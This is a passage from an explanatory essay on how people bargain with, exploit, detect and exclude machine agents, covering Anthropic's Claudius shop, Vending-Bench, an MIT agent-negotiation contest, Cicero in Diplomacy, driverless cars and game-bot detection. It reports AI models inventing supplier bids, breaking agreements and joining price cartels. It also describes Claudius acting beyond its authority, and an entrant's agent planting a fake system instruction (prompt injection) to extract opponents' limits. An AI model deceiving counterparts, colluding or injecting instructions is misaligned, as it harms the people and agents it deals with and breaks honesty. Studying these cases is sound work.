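The supervisor, Seymour, helped less than it appeared to. With Seymour in place, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the business more than discounts would have. Anthropic notes that Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so a second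 copy of a model is probably not a very independent check. The shared blind spots may also explain why the newsroom's forgery worked on both.

Some of the improvement came from the customers, who had begun to tire of asking for discounts and were trying other tricks. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed this without evidence. It then confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

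Another employee reported seeing people take food without paying. Claudius had no power to hire anyone, but it offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Some of the traps involved no lie. An engineer proposed a contract to lock in a January price for a large quantity of onions, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

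Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It had added no special defences against manipulation in either phase. By late 2025 its employees had largely stopped attacking Claudius because the novelty had worn off, so Anthropic turned to the newspaper.

### Trials with newer models

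The 2026 trials suggest that not every new model is too nice for business. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation, models manage vending machines for a year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and finished with a record average balance of $11,182. Vending Times (2026) reported that it also broke 11 agreements with competing models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one.

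Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a model behaved more honestly than its predecessors but earned less. The model still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors had, and the company found none of the deception it had seen in them. The comparison can't show that honesty caused the lower earnings, because the models differ in other ways.

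The simulation has no human customers, so a good score doesn't show that a model could resist manipulation by people in a newsroom. An agent willing to deceive a supplier can still accept a forged document as genuine.

Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco in 2026, with an AI manager called Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. This resembles the memory problem that Anthropic suspected in Claudius. An agent that forgets its own rules would struggle to notice when a customer misquotes them. But few people seem to have tried to cheat Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's visit to the shop, which had hardly any customers and was losing money.

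Neither the simulation nor the shop tested a newer model against the newsroom's attacks, so it is unclear whether a fake rule or forged minutes would still work.

### Bargaining over 100 points

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a bargaining experiment with 78 people at the University of Osaka. In each of ten rounds, participants divided 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and they knew which they faced. The players exchanged only offers, so the experiment cannot show whether people lie more to a machine.

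In each round, the first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses the final offer too, both get nothing. After one refusal, the first player's points are worth 60% of their original value and the second player's 40%. After two refusals, they are worth 36% and 16%.

Two players who care only about their own points can work backwards from the end. In the final stage, the first player could keep practically all 100 points, which would then be worth 36 to him. The second player therefore has to offer him 60 points in her counteroffer, since 60% of 60 is 36. She would keep 40, worth 16 to her. Knowing this, the first player can offer her 16 points at the start, and she has no reason to refuse.

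Almost nobody made such a low offer, either to a person or to the AI:

| | Person | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, with a possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Participants' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds that ended with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
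| Average earnings of participants who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |

Participants offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered a person. The difference was statistically significant, but each group's 130 offers came from only 26 people, so they carry less information than offers from 130 different people would.

Fu and colleagues attribute the lower offers to weaker concern for the AI. But average offers hardly rose in the third group, where the AI's points could become another participant's payment. Perhaps the link was too indirect, since the researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. Participants had to work out for themselves that the points they gave away might go to someone else. Many said afterwards that the rule had not affected their decisions much. Strategy may also partly explain the lower offers, since people who faced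 the AI were somewhat more likely to report testing how little it would accept.

The same rule clearly affected responders, who accepted 98% of the AI's low offers when a person might benefit, compared with 86% when nobody would. They probably didn't want to take money from another person. Greed doesn't explain the difference, because in the third group a participant's own points counted towards their payment only half the time, so refusing an offer out of annoyance cost them less.

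#### How much of the difference came from the AI's play

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because GPT-5.4 also bargained differently from a person. It opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. When it refused an offer, it counteroffered the participant 58 points on average, while people who refused another person's offer counteroffered 27.

This partly explains why participants who moved first earned more against the AI. Players in human pairs refused an opening offer only 15 times, but in 11 of those rounds neither player earned anything. When the AI refused a participant's first offer, its generous counteroffer usually led to a deal.

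The AI's counteroffers gave participants no reason to provoke a refusal. A counteroffer of 58 points was worth about 35 to the participant after the delay, whereas a participant whose offer of 40 was accepted kept 60. The AI also lost by refusing. It usually kept about 42 points in its counteroffer, which were worth only 17 after the delay, nearly always less than the offer it had just turned down.

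### When only the label differs

Godazgar and colleagues' three-player bargaining experiment tested the label's effect more cleanly, because every player was human, whatever their label. Proposers who were labelled human and faced one opponent of each label offered the "human" an average of 3.33 points and the "AI" 2.39, or 28% less. The reduction in Osaka was 8%, but sharing among three players is a rather different problem from reaching a deal with one opponent.

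Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review suggest that labeling a negotiator as a machine can affect two-party bargaining in either direction. In consumer scenarios designed by Shen and Jin (2024), people adjusted their counteroffers less with an algorithm because they thought its prices were more accurate and better informed. If customers take a machine's price more seriously, a seller could gain from disclosing that it uses one. In job negotiations described by Sondern and colleagues (2025), people expected less trust and a less satisfying experience with an AI, and giving it an avatar didn't help. These negotiations were imagined, so they are better evidence of what people expect or intend than of what they would do with money at stake.

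The ultimatum-game experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether people refuse low offers more readily from a machine than from a person. In the last five rounds of the Osaka experiment, participants were more tolerant of the AI's low offers than of a person's. Fu and colleagues suggest that, with experience, people came to see a person's low offer as deliberate and therefore more worth punishing.

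The format of the negotiation may also matter. Chen and Huang (2026), also described by Fu and colleagues, had people play shopkeepers who bought stock from language-model suppliers. The results mostly resembled those between people, but the models obtained higher prices when the shopkeepers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Perhaps conversation helps people resist a model's price. It also lets them deceive the model, but the best evidence for that is still the vending machine, which was not compared with a human shopkeeper.

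### Agents built to face other agents

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition that shows how people prepare when they know the other negotiator is a machine. Participants from more than 40 countries each wrote instructions for an AI agent, which then negotiated with everyone else's agents over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

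Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, summed up the conventional wisdom as "Why be polite to a machine?" One entrant's instructions said that fairness did not matter, "only winning". Other agents often walked away from that entrant's agent, so it closed few good deals.

To measure these differences, the researchers had a language model score every set of instructions for warmth and for dominance, which here means assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an early version of the research paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues, reports that warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents got more for themselves in the deals they reached, but created less value for the two sides together. An agent could be both warm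 and dominant. "Therapist 2.0", which had instructions to build rapport above all and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal, did well on both counts.

These are correlations. People who ask for warmth may also write better instructions in other ways, so adding a few friendly phrases to bad instructions might achieve little.

#### A planted instruction

Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value, used a trick that would hardly work on a person. It sent its opponent a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked the opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many opponents complied, revealing how far they would go. Whenever they then proposed something worse than their final offer, Inject+Voss replied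 "how am I supposed to do that?", a question popularised by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for hiding commands in text that an agent reads. It works much like Barry's compliance rule, because in both cases the agent obeys a message that falsely claims authority over it. The designer had some experience, and told the organisers about working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

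Inject+Voss didn't win overall. The rankings also counted how satisfied the opposing agents were, and it finished in the bottom 4% on this measure. The winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards against revealing this preparation. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed.

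A firm that negotiates once with a stranger and cares only about price might still prefer Inject+Voss. The scoring rewarded satisfying the opponent, but in a real one-off sale a dissatisfied software agent may have no way to retaliate, though its owner might if they found out what had happened.

The competition had no group of entrants who expected to face people, so it cannot show how much knowing they would face machines changed their designs. Every agent also ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model might not follow the planted instruction. The results may not apply to human opponents either. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to an AI's warmth as they would to a person's.

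Buyers with weaker agents can lose money even when the seller doesn't try to trick them. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated shopping negotiations in which buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. An agent can also harm its owner without being manipulated. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but the agent agreed to pay $900.

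### Whether people press harder on a model that gives way

If people can tell that an agent concedes easily, they have a reason to demand more from it. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which compares how people and models trade. It is a conjecture, because people and models never played in the same game in their experiment.

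In one study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Every player valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each had private values for the other colours, from 10 cents to $1. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents. If the first player gives the second a blue chip in exchange for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

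The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. But people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often gave away more than they requested, sometimes at a loss. In the example above, a buyer who offered two green chips for the blue one would lose 10 cents and the seller would gain 80. Other models readily accepted such offers.

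Qian and colleagues suggest that people who recognise that a model tends to concede "may rationally adopt more aggressive strategies". They also think that people who repeatedly face very demanding agents might give up their own habits of fairness.

Some evidence is consistent with the first conjecture. In Wang and colleagues' study, students took more advantage of agents that always cooperated than of agents that sometimes didn't. Stern found that the more her colleagues negotiated with Claudius, the more it weakened, and they kept negotiating. In Osaka, people made lower offers to GPT-5.4 than to one another.

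But the Osaka experiment gives little evidence that people *learn* to press harder on a machine. Opening offers fell over the ten rounds at about the same pace whether participants faced people or the AI. GPT-5.4 refused 18% of opening offers below 50 points, slightly more than people did. It was generous only in its counteroffers, which most rounds never reached.

The conjecture also depends on models continuing to concede. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two models Qian and colleagues tested, date from 2024. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a study of language models in the ultimatum game, found that some offered more than half of the money, and that models offered even more when the responder was human. Others offered almost as little as a purely selfish player would. People who assume every machine will concede will therefore sometimes be wrong, and Claude Opus 5's broken agreements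 suggest that the mistake could be expensive.

A direct test would have people bargain repeatedly with an opponent that follows the same conceding strategy, but tell some of them that the opponent is a person and others that it is a machine.

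## Groups that face a machine: exclusion, coalitions and shared knowledge

When two parties bargain, neither gets a deal without the other, so even someone who dislikes a machine has to offer it something it will accept. But when there are three players and any two can make a deal, two people can leave the machine out. They can also attack it together, or tell each other what they have learned about how it plays.

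A player who cares only about her own money can do better by making a deal with the machine than with another person. Suppose the three of them have £12 to share, and any two can settle the division. If the other person insists on £6 and the machine will accept £4, she earns £6 with the person and £8 with the machine. An agent with a reputation for accepting little should therefore get into many deals, though on poor terms. People will leave it out only if they have a reason other than the size of their own share, such as preferring that a person get the money or doubting that the machine will keep to an agreement.

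### Three players and 12 points

The experiment in which Godazgar and colleagues put machine labels on human players can show both exclusion and poor terms. The players formed 776 groups of three and stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, they had 12 points to divide on a triangular grid, where each cell stood for one possible division. They moved to the cell they wanted and could change their minds at any time, but they could not talk. A division became final once two players had stayed on its cell for ten seconds. The third player got her share of that division only if she joined them. The value of each point fell steadily from 25.5p at the start of a round to zero after two minutes.

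Each player saw the other two players' labels but not her own. A player labelled "AI" therefore had no reason to start out playing differently, and could not know why the others offered her so little.

| Group | Average earnings per round, labelled human | Average earnings per round, labelled AI | Sum for the three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "humans" | 80.5p | – | £2.42 |
| Two "humans", one "AI" | 88.2p | 65.9p | £2.42 |
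| One "human", two "AIs" | 87.3p | 75.6p | £2.39 |
| Three "AIs" | – | 76.8p | £2.30 |

The groups earned similar amounts in total, so the labels mostly affected how the money was divided. The AI label reduced a player's earnings mainly in mixed groups. A player who was the only one labelled AI did worst, earning 22p less than their partners. When all three players were labelled AI, each earned only about 4p less than players in groups where everyone was labelled human. Players labelled human earned more in mixed groups than in groups where everyone had that label.

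#### Worse terms or fewer deals

In the mixed groups, players labelled human shared in the final deal in 88.2% of rounds, while those labelled AI did so in 83.5%. When they had a share, the "humans" earned 99.6p on average and the "AIs" 87.3p.

Worse terms account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. Pay within agreements differed by 12.3p, and players were in an agreement about 86% of the time, so worse terms made a difference of 10.6p a round. Inclusion differed by 4.7 percentage points, and an agreement paid about 93p on average, so exclusion made a difference of 4.4p a round. Godazgar and colleagues adapted the game from an experiment in which women earned less than men, mostly because the other players left them out. A rule that guaranteed everyone a place in the deal would have helped those women more than the players labelled AI.

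Most agreements (58%) included all three players, but players labelled AI still earned about 12p less in these. A three-way deal can be lopsided because two players can finish it without the third. Once two players have settled on a cell that gives the third two points, she can accept that or try to lure one of them away before the ten seconds are up.

When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, 63% of their two-way deals were with the "human". Players labelled AI who faced the same choice made 53% of their two-way deals with the "human", which is compatible with no preference. The players did not know their own labels, so solidarity among "AIs" can't explain this difference. A likelier reason is that both players must agree to a deal. In a group with two "humans", each sees one "human" and one "AI", and if both prefer the "human", they choose each other.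 In a group with one "human", both of the others may want that player as a partner, but the "human" sees two "AIs" and has no reason to favour either.

Godazgar and colleagues had also predicted that people would keep more points for themselves in two-way deals with an AI. On average, people kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "human" one. After allowing for repeated play, the estimated difference was 0.18 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The researchers' planned one-sided test would have counted this as significant for points but not for money, so the prediction has no clear support. People opened with lower offers to the "AIs" but kept little more in the final two-way deals, so the "AIs" do not seem to have been the cheap partners of the £12 example. The worse terms for "AIs" seem to have come more from three-way deals.

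#### Speaking for a person

Half of the groups read that an "AI" might be acting for another player who had handed over the decisions. If people treat machines badly because no human loses, this should have narrowed the gap. The gap was 16.0p when the AI was supposedly independent and 14.8p when it was a delegate. The data give little sign of an effect large enough to matter, but could not quite rule one out. This agrees with Dvorak and colleagues' finding that people become less fair when a language model decides for someone.

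The gap also did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds, although players had plenty of time to see that the "AIs" bargained just like people. Players labelled human even favoured human opponents slightly more in their opening offers as the rounds went on. Low offers may have persisted because a player who gets poor offers and risks being left with nothing will often accept one, and the others then learn that poor offers work.

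### Choosing between a person and a bot

People can also learn to prefer a machine if it is a better partner and they can see that it is. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three studies with 975 people in Britain and the United States. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points met a different pair of candidates. She could send both a question, and each could reply. She then either kept the points or invested them in one candidate, who received 30 points and returned as many as he liked.

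Some candidates were GPT-4o bots with no instructions about how generous to be. They returned about 19 of the 30 points, while people returned 11 or 12. A selector who always chose bots would have nearly doubled her money.

When the bots were not identified, selectors chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%. The bots' messages were about two and a half times as long as people's, so selectors could have told them apart. Picking the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that had one. But selectors expected almost the same return from both, about 13 or 14 points. They wrongly attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's greed to bots.

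In the second study, icons showed half of the groups who was a bot:

| Selectors who could see the labels | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Last five rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |

The early preference for people did not come from mistrust, since even in the first two rounds selectors expected bots to return at least as much as people. Perhaps they wanted a person to have the money, as Ben did in the dictator game. By the last round, they expected about 18 points from a bot and 13 from a person, according to *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' shorter report on the first two studies. The labels also reduced what selectors lost through poor choices from 3.9 points a round to 2.7.

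A third study, with 18 rounds, again found an early bias against labelled bots and a later preference for them. Without labels, selectors also came to favour bots eventually, but by then many had stopped investing at all.

In the last five rounds with labels, the bots were chosen more often than the human candidates but earned less. Each bot was chosen 54% of the time and kept about 11 points when chosen, an average of roughly 6 points a round. Each human candidate was chosen 39% of the time and kept about 18, an average of roughly 7 a round. The human candidates returned less as the rounds went on rather than trying to match the bots' generosity. In the ten-round study, this made up for being chosen less often, but in the longer study it did not.

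#### What people could learn in each experiment

In Jiang and colleagues' game, people could learn that the "bot" label was useful, because it predicted a return 7 points higher. In the bargaining game, the AI label predicted nothing about the player who carried it, so the most people could have learned from experience was to ignore it.

Selectors also had unusually good feedback. After every round they saw what both the chosen and the rejected candidate had decided to return, so a selector who avoided bots still learned how much she was losing by it. Outside the laboratory, someone who avoids a machine rarely learns what it would have returned, so an early bias could last much longer. In the bargaining game, players saw only the deals that went through, and nobody saw what would have happened if they had offered an "AI" a fair share from the start.

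The tasks also differ, because a selector gives up nothing by choosing a generous bot, whereas in the bargaining game every extra point for an "AI" had to come from somebody else. Together with the experiments on pairs, this suggests that a good record can lead people to choose a machine, but there is less reason to think it will lead them to give the machine an equal share.

### Cicero among people who did not know

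The game Diplomacy gives people much more scope to combine against a machine. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map. Every turn, they talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. If an attacker and a defender have equal support, nothing moves, so a player usually needs another's help to advance, but promises are not binding. If several neighbours attack a player, she will probably lose, however well she plans.

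Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, combined a language model with a planning system. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then chose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages to fit this plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. The seven players in a game share a total score of 100%, so an average player gets about 14%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

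Cicero's opponents did not know that they were playing a program. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but not which games were involved. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the team kept this secret to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because it expected that players who knew about the program would try to find it and then favour it or turn on it. In Meta's earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy that has no conversation, several players said that they had tried to identify the program specifically in order to attack it, though they often could not.

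No player seems to have realized during the 40 games that Cicero was a machine. One mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but it did not spread. It probably helped that players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players took Cicero's odd messages for the mistakes of people in a hurry.

The 25.8% score therefore measures how well Cicero played while it appeared to be human. It does not show how an equally skilful program would do if its six opponents knew which player it was.

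### Cicero among people who were looking for it

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) came closer to answering this. They ran 24 games and told the players beforehand that a computer was taking part. The players marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and guessed after each turn which of the others were human.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Each game had only two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other places. The copies held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. Cicero was clearly strong, but the people were usually outnumbered and could hardly have formed an alliance against all the machines.

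The researchers measured how well people spotted the program with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of bots the player caught. A perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and people who had met Cicero in an earlier game did better than newcomers. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know it may be there. The final score is weaker evidence than it looks, because most opponents were bots and a player who accused everyone would also have scored about 0.8 on the usual version of this measure. Some of the improvement may have come from people realising how many bots there were. The advantage of returning players is more convincing, because it suggests they recognised something from the earlier game.

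People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their about 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), and 45 of their about 2,280 messages to other people (2.0%), so the rate was between two and three times as high for Cicero. The paper's own figures, 3.7% and 0.6%, suggest a sixfold difference because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent, although more than twice as many went to Cicero. The researchers think people lied more freely to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

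People showed no sign of betraying Cicero more often than they betrayed each other. Software that compared promised moves with actual ones flagged broken promises in 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to other people. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so the small difference between these rates means little.

People also thought that 14% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from humans, although Cicero broke its promises less often than people did. Suggestions to people who had planned a different move worked 21% of the time when they came from another person, but only 11% when they came from Cicero. Because the game depends on allies, this could be the most damaging effect of being recognised. But recognition may not explain the whole difference, since Cicero also wrote differently and the players were only guessing which player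 was Cicero.

Players can use what they learn about a machine to imitate it as well as to beat it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' and players' stories about surprising AI behaviour. In one, an expert copied ideas from Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without conversation, and then stayed level with the program for a long time in a tournament.

### Stepping out in front of a driverless car

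In all these games, people had to work out how a machine would behave. Everyone already knows that the makers of a driverless car have gone to great lengths to stop it from hitting people, which is the most important thing to know about how it will behave.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyze what pedestrians will do with this knowledge. The situation resembles the game of Chicken. A pedestrian wants to cross a road as a car approaches, and each would rather go first. The payoffs below are invented, with the pedestrian's listed first. One point represents the loss from a short wait.

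| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −200 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomizes. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. The pedestrian does better in the first and the car in the second, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

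The pedestrian can't be certain that a human driver will stop, because the driver may be looking at a phone or may be the sort of person who speeds up. Let *p* be the chance that the car doesn't stop. She loses 1,000 × *p* points on average if she steps out and 1 point if she waits, so she should step out only if *p* is below one in 1,000. If one driver in 200 would fail to stop, she would lose 5 points on average by stepping out, so she waits.

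Now suppose that a driverless car fails to stop only once in 10,000 times. Stepping out then carries an expected loss of a tenth of a point, so she goes. The car does best by giving way, and she has become a Stackelberg leader. The car loses its turn because it is so reliable, since neither her feelings about machines nor the car's payoffs have changed.

Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross more or less as they pleased in front of self-driving cars. This might make city centres more pleasant for people on foot, but it would slow the cars and could discourage passengers from using them.

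The model leaves out several reasons for pedestrians to wait. Even a cautious car can't stop instantly, and a pedestrian may misjudge the distance or fail to notice that the next car has a human driver. Many people also wait out of politeness or habit, though the experiments on guilt suggest that politeness may matter less when the car is empty.

In an early field experiment, pedestrians did not rush to take advantage of a car that seemed to have no driver. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid the driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. This kept the behaviour human and changed only the label, in a real-world setting. Pedestrians mostly crossed as usual, and had difficulty only when the car moved just as they were about to step out.

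But a single encounter with an unfamiliar car is a poor test of Millard-Ball's prediction, which is about people who have *learned* that such cars stop. A better test would compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings, over several years as the driverless cars become familiar. It would also have to distinguish people who deliberately take advantage of the car's caution from those who simply trust it to stop, since its makers want people to have that trust, to some extent.

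### Why a weakness in one copy is a weakness in all

The cars in a company's fleet run much the same software, so anyone who learns how one of them reacts knows how they all react, and can tell other people. Human drivers differ, so knowing that one is timid is little help in predicting how the next will behave.

This changes whether looking for weaknesses is worthwhile. Suppose trying something odd costs £1 and has a one-in-500 chance of revealing a trick worth £10 each time somebody uses it. Against a human opponent met only once, the attempt is worth 2p on average, which is less than it costs. If 1,000 people will each meet a copy of the same agent, the trick is worth £10,000 to them together, so the attempt is worth £20 on average. The person who makes it still pays the £1 alone, so the search works best when people share their findings, as the poker professionals did against Libratus,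 or when one person can meet many copies.

In 2023, activists protesting against driverless taxis in San Francisco discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop one, and they posted videos encouraging others to try it. The trick needed no skill and worked on one taxi after another, whereas a human driver would have got out and removed the cone.

Copies of a machine agent can share a reputation even if they don't look alike. The bots in Jiang and colleagues' experiments had different names and personalities, but the variance of their returns within a round was only about a quarter of the variance among people. A selector who met one bot therefore learned a lot about the rest. This helped the bots because people learned that they were generous, but a bad reputation would have spread just as quickly.

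The maker can also repair every copy at once, which no one can do with human drivers. A sudden change in a poker program costs its opponents only money. On the road, people who have learned to rely on a car's caution could get hurt if an update makes it less cautious, or if they step out in front of another company's car. The makers also have few ways to discourage people from stepping out. In the crossing game, a one-in-500 chance that the car won't stop would be enough to keep pedestrians on the pavement, but no company could program a car to do that.

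## How machine players are detected, excluded or made to identify themselves

People who played Diplomacy against Cicero could use only its moves and messages to guess which opponents were machines. A company that runs an online game can record every click a player makes and compare it with those of millions of others. The company also writes the rules, so it can ban a machine, put it in a separate group or require it to carry a label.

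### How game companies recognise bots

In online role-playing games (MMORPGs), people use bots to collect virtual gold while they do something else. In online poker, bots win real money from customers who think they are playing people.

An account that plays 22 hours a day all week almost certainly belongs to a program, or to several people taking turns. Most bots are less obvious, so companies also look at the timing of an account's actions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, compared the network traffic of people and bots in the game Ragnarok Online. The bots sent their commands at more regular intervals. A slow connection also slowed people down more than bots, because people had to wait to see what had happened on the screen.

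Mouse movements and repetitive behavior can also reveal a bot. For *Battle of Botcraft* (2009), Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues recorded the mouse and keyboard input of people playing World of Warcraft and of Glider, a bot that plays the game for its user. The bot often moved the pointer in a perfectly straight line, which people seldom do. In *You Are a Game Bot!* (2016), Lee, Woo and colleagues measured how closely an account's actions in one period resembled its actions in others. A bot that walks the same route and kills the same monsters for hours scores very high on this measure.

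Poker sites can also compare accounts. Two people rarely bet in the same way over tens of thousands of hands, so several accounts with nearly identical statistics are probably running the same program. In online chess, cheats are usually people who copy moves from a program, and timing can also reveal this. A player who takes six seconds to make an obvious recapture and six seconds to find a move that would take a grandmaster ten minutes is probably copying from a program.

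Each of these signs also fits some people, so companies train a classifier to weigh them together. It learns how much each measurement should count from accounts already known to be human or automated. Playing 16 hours a day may mean little if the player chats and wanders about, but a lot if the account repeats the same 40 clicks. The classifier scores every account, and the company sets the score at which it acts. However, most of the known bots were caught earlier, so the classifier is best at finding the kinds of bot that the company could already recognise.

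### Why most of the accused may be human

Even an accurate classifier makes many false accusations when bots are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a game's 100,000 accounts are bots, and the classifier flags 95% of the bots and only 1% of the people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 950 | 50 |
| People | 990 | 98,010 |

More than half of the 1,940 flagged accounts belong to people. The company could raise the threshold until the classifier flagged only one person in 1,000, but it would then miss more bots. If the classifier still caught 70% of the bots, it would flag 700 bots and 99 people, so about one flag in eight would be wrong.

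Testing the flagged accounts again a week later is of limited help, because the same people are likely to fail again. Someone who plays for long hours with a very regular rhythm this week will probably do so next week, and a disabled player's equipment will probably still produce unusual input. If the mistakes were random, only about ten of the 990 people would fail twice.

A sensible company therefore uses the score to decide whom to investigate and relies on other evidence before it punishes anyone. A moderator can watch the account play or start a conversation with the player. Some poker sites have asked suspected players to film themselves playing. These checks take time and annoy honest customers, which limits how many people a company can check.

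### How bot makers respond

Bot makers study the detector much as poker professionals studied Libratus. They program their bots to add random delays, copy recorded human mouse movements and take breaks as if to sleep. If the game scans the player's computer for suspicious software, they may run the bot on a second computer that reads the first one's screen.

Companies can make their detection methods harder to work out by delaying bans and then banning many accounts at once. A bot maker whose account is banned minutes after a change to the program has a good idea of what gave it away, but the cause is much harder to find when thousands of accounts are banned together weeks later. The drawback is that the bots keep playing in the meantime.

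Disguising a bot also makes it less productive. A poker bot that goes offline for eight hours a night plays a third fewer hands than one that runs all day, and a gold-collecting bot that takes detours collects less gold. Detection can therefore limit the harm even from bots that are never caught.

In 2005, Blizzard's detection software caught early users of Glider, a bot that played Blizzard's game World of Warcraft, and Glider's maker, MDY, changed the program to avoid detection. In 2010, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still found MDY liable under a separate law against selling tools that get around access controls. The same court later faced the question of what a shop can do about AI agents.

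### Bans, refunds and separate pools

Banning a bot doesn't compensate the players who have already lost to it, but poker sites can return some of their money because they hold players' balances and record every hand. In 2019, partypoker announced that it had closed more than 270 bot accounts in four months and redistributed over $700,000 to affected players. Such refunds depend on catching the bot before its owner withdraws the winnings.

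The free chess site Lichess gives rating points back to players who recently lost to a cheat. It also pairs accounts marked for cheating with one another. A banned cheat can open a new account within minutes, but one who still gets games may take a while to notice the change. This pairing is easier on the site's moderators, but harder on players marked by mistake, who may lose to chess programs without knowing why.

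Lichess lets developers register a program as a bot. The bot is labelled and can play anyone who accepts its challenge, but it can't join the pool in which the site pairs people automatically. Players can therefore choose to test themselves against a machine, and those who don't should meet one only if it is playing undeclared.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

Games companies mostly deal with uninvited bots, but an online shop faces a harder case when its own customer sends the bot. In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can find and buy things for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the user's own computer fetches the pages, so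 Perplexity's servers never contact the shop directly.

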